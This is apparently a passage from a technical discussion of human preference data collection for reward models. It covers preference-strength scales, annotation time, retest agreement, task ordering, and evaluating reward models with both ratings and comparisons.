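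The main evidence for asking how much better one answer is comes from *HelpSteer2-Preference*, where using the strength of preference raised the reward model's score from 91.5 to 92.7. It helped only with the scaled loss, and it made almost no difference when the researchers trained a language model with DPO (52.9 against 52.8 on Arena-Hard). The estimate of extra time comes from Whitfill and Slocum's labellers, who said that stating an amount made each judgment take 6% to 10% longer. Choosing from a short list should take no longer than stating an amount.

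A short list of options can't express very large differences. With the scaled loss, "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better", while Whitfill and Slocum's medical correction was worth 500 times as much as one improvement in style. Another inference is that where a few errors are far more serious than the rest, a developer could add a separate question about serious harm instead of relying on the scale.

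Unless people repeat some judgments using the same method, a developer can't tell whether ratings and comparisons conflict because the methods differ or because people are inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used 75 repeated comparisons, with the earlier choices hidden, which is only enough to estimate retest agreement to within about 10 percentage points. Getting within 5 points takes about 330 repeats, or 17 hours at three minutes each. The repeats should include close pairs as well as easy ones, and should come from many people, since one person's repeats are weak evidence of how consistent others are.

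Recording the order of the tasks is useful only if the order varies, and it did not vary in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. That dataset includes 24,698 written justifications for individual preferences. If half of these had come from people who compared first, each half would have been several times the 2,200 comparisons needed to detect a rise from 69% to 73% in the earlier example, although judgments from the same person are not fully independent. The record should also include which answer came first, the time between the tasks, and an anonymous code for each annotator, so that others can separate these influences.

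Evaluating reward models with both ratings and comparisons guards against choosing one only because its training data was collected with the same method as the test. Bansal and colleagues found that this match helped mainly when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. A developer can limit the cost by using one method for every output and the other for a random sample. If the two methods lead to different choices, the developer has to decide which is closer to real use. Rating is closer if people see one answer at a time, and comparison is closer if they pick from several drafts.
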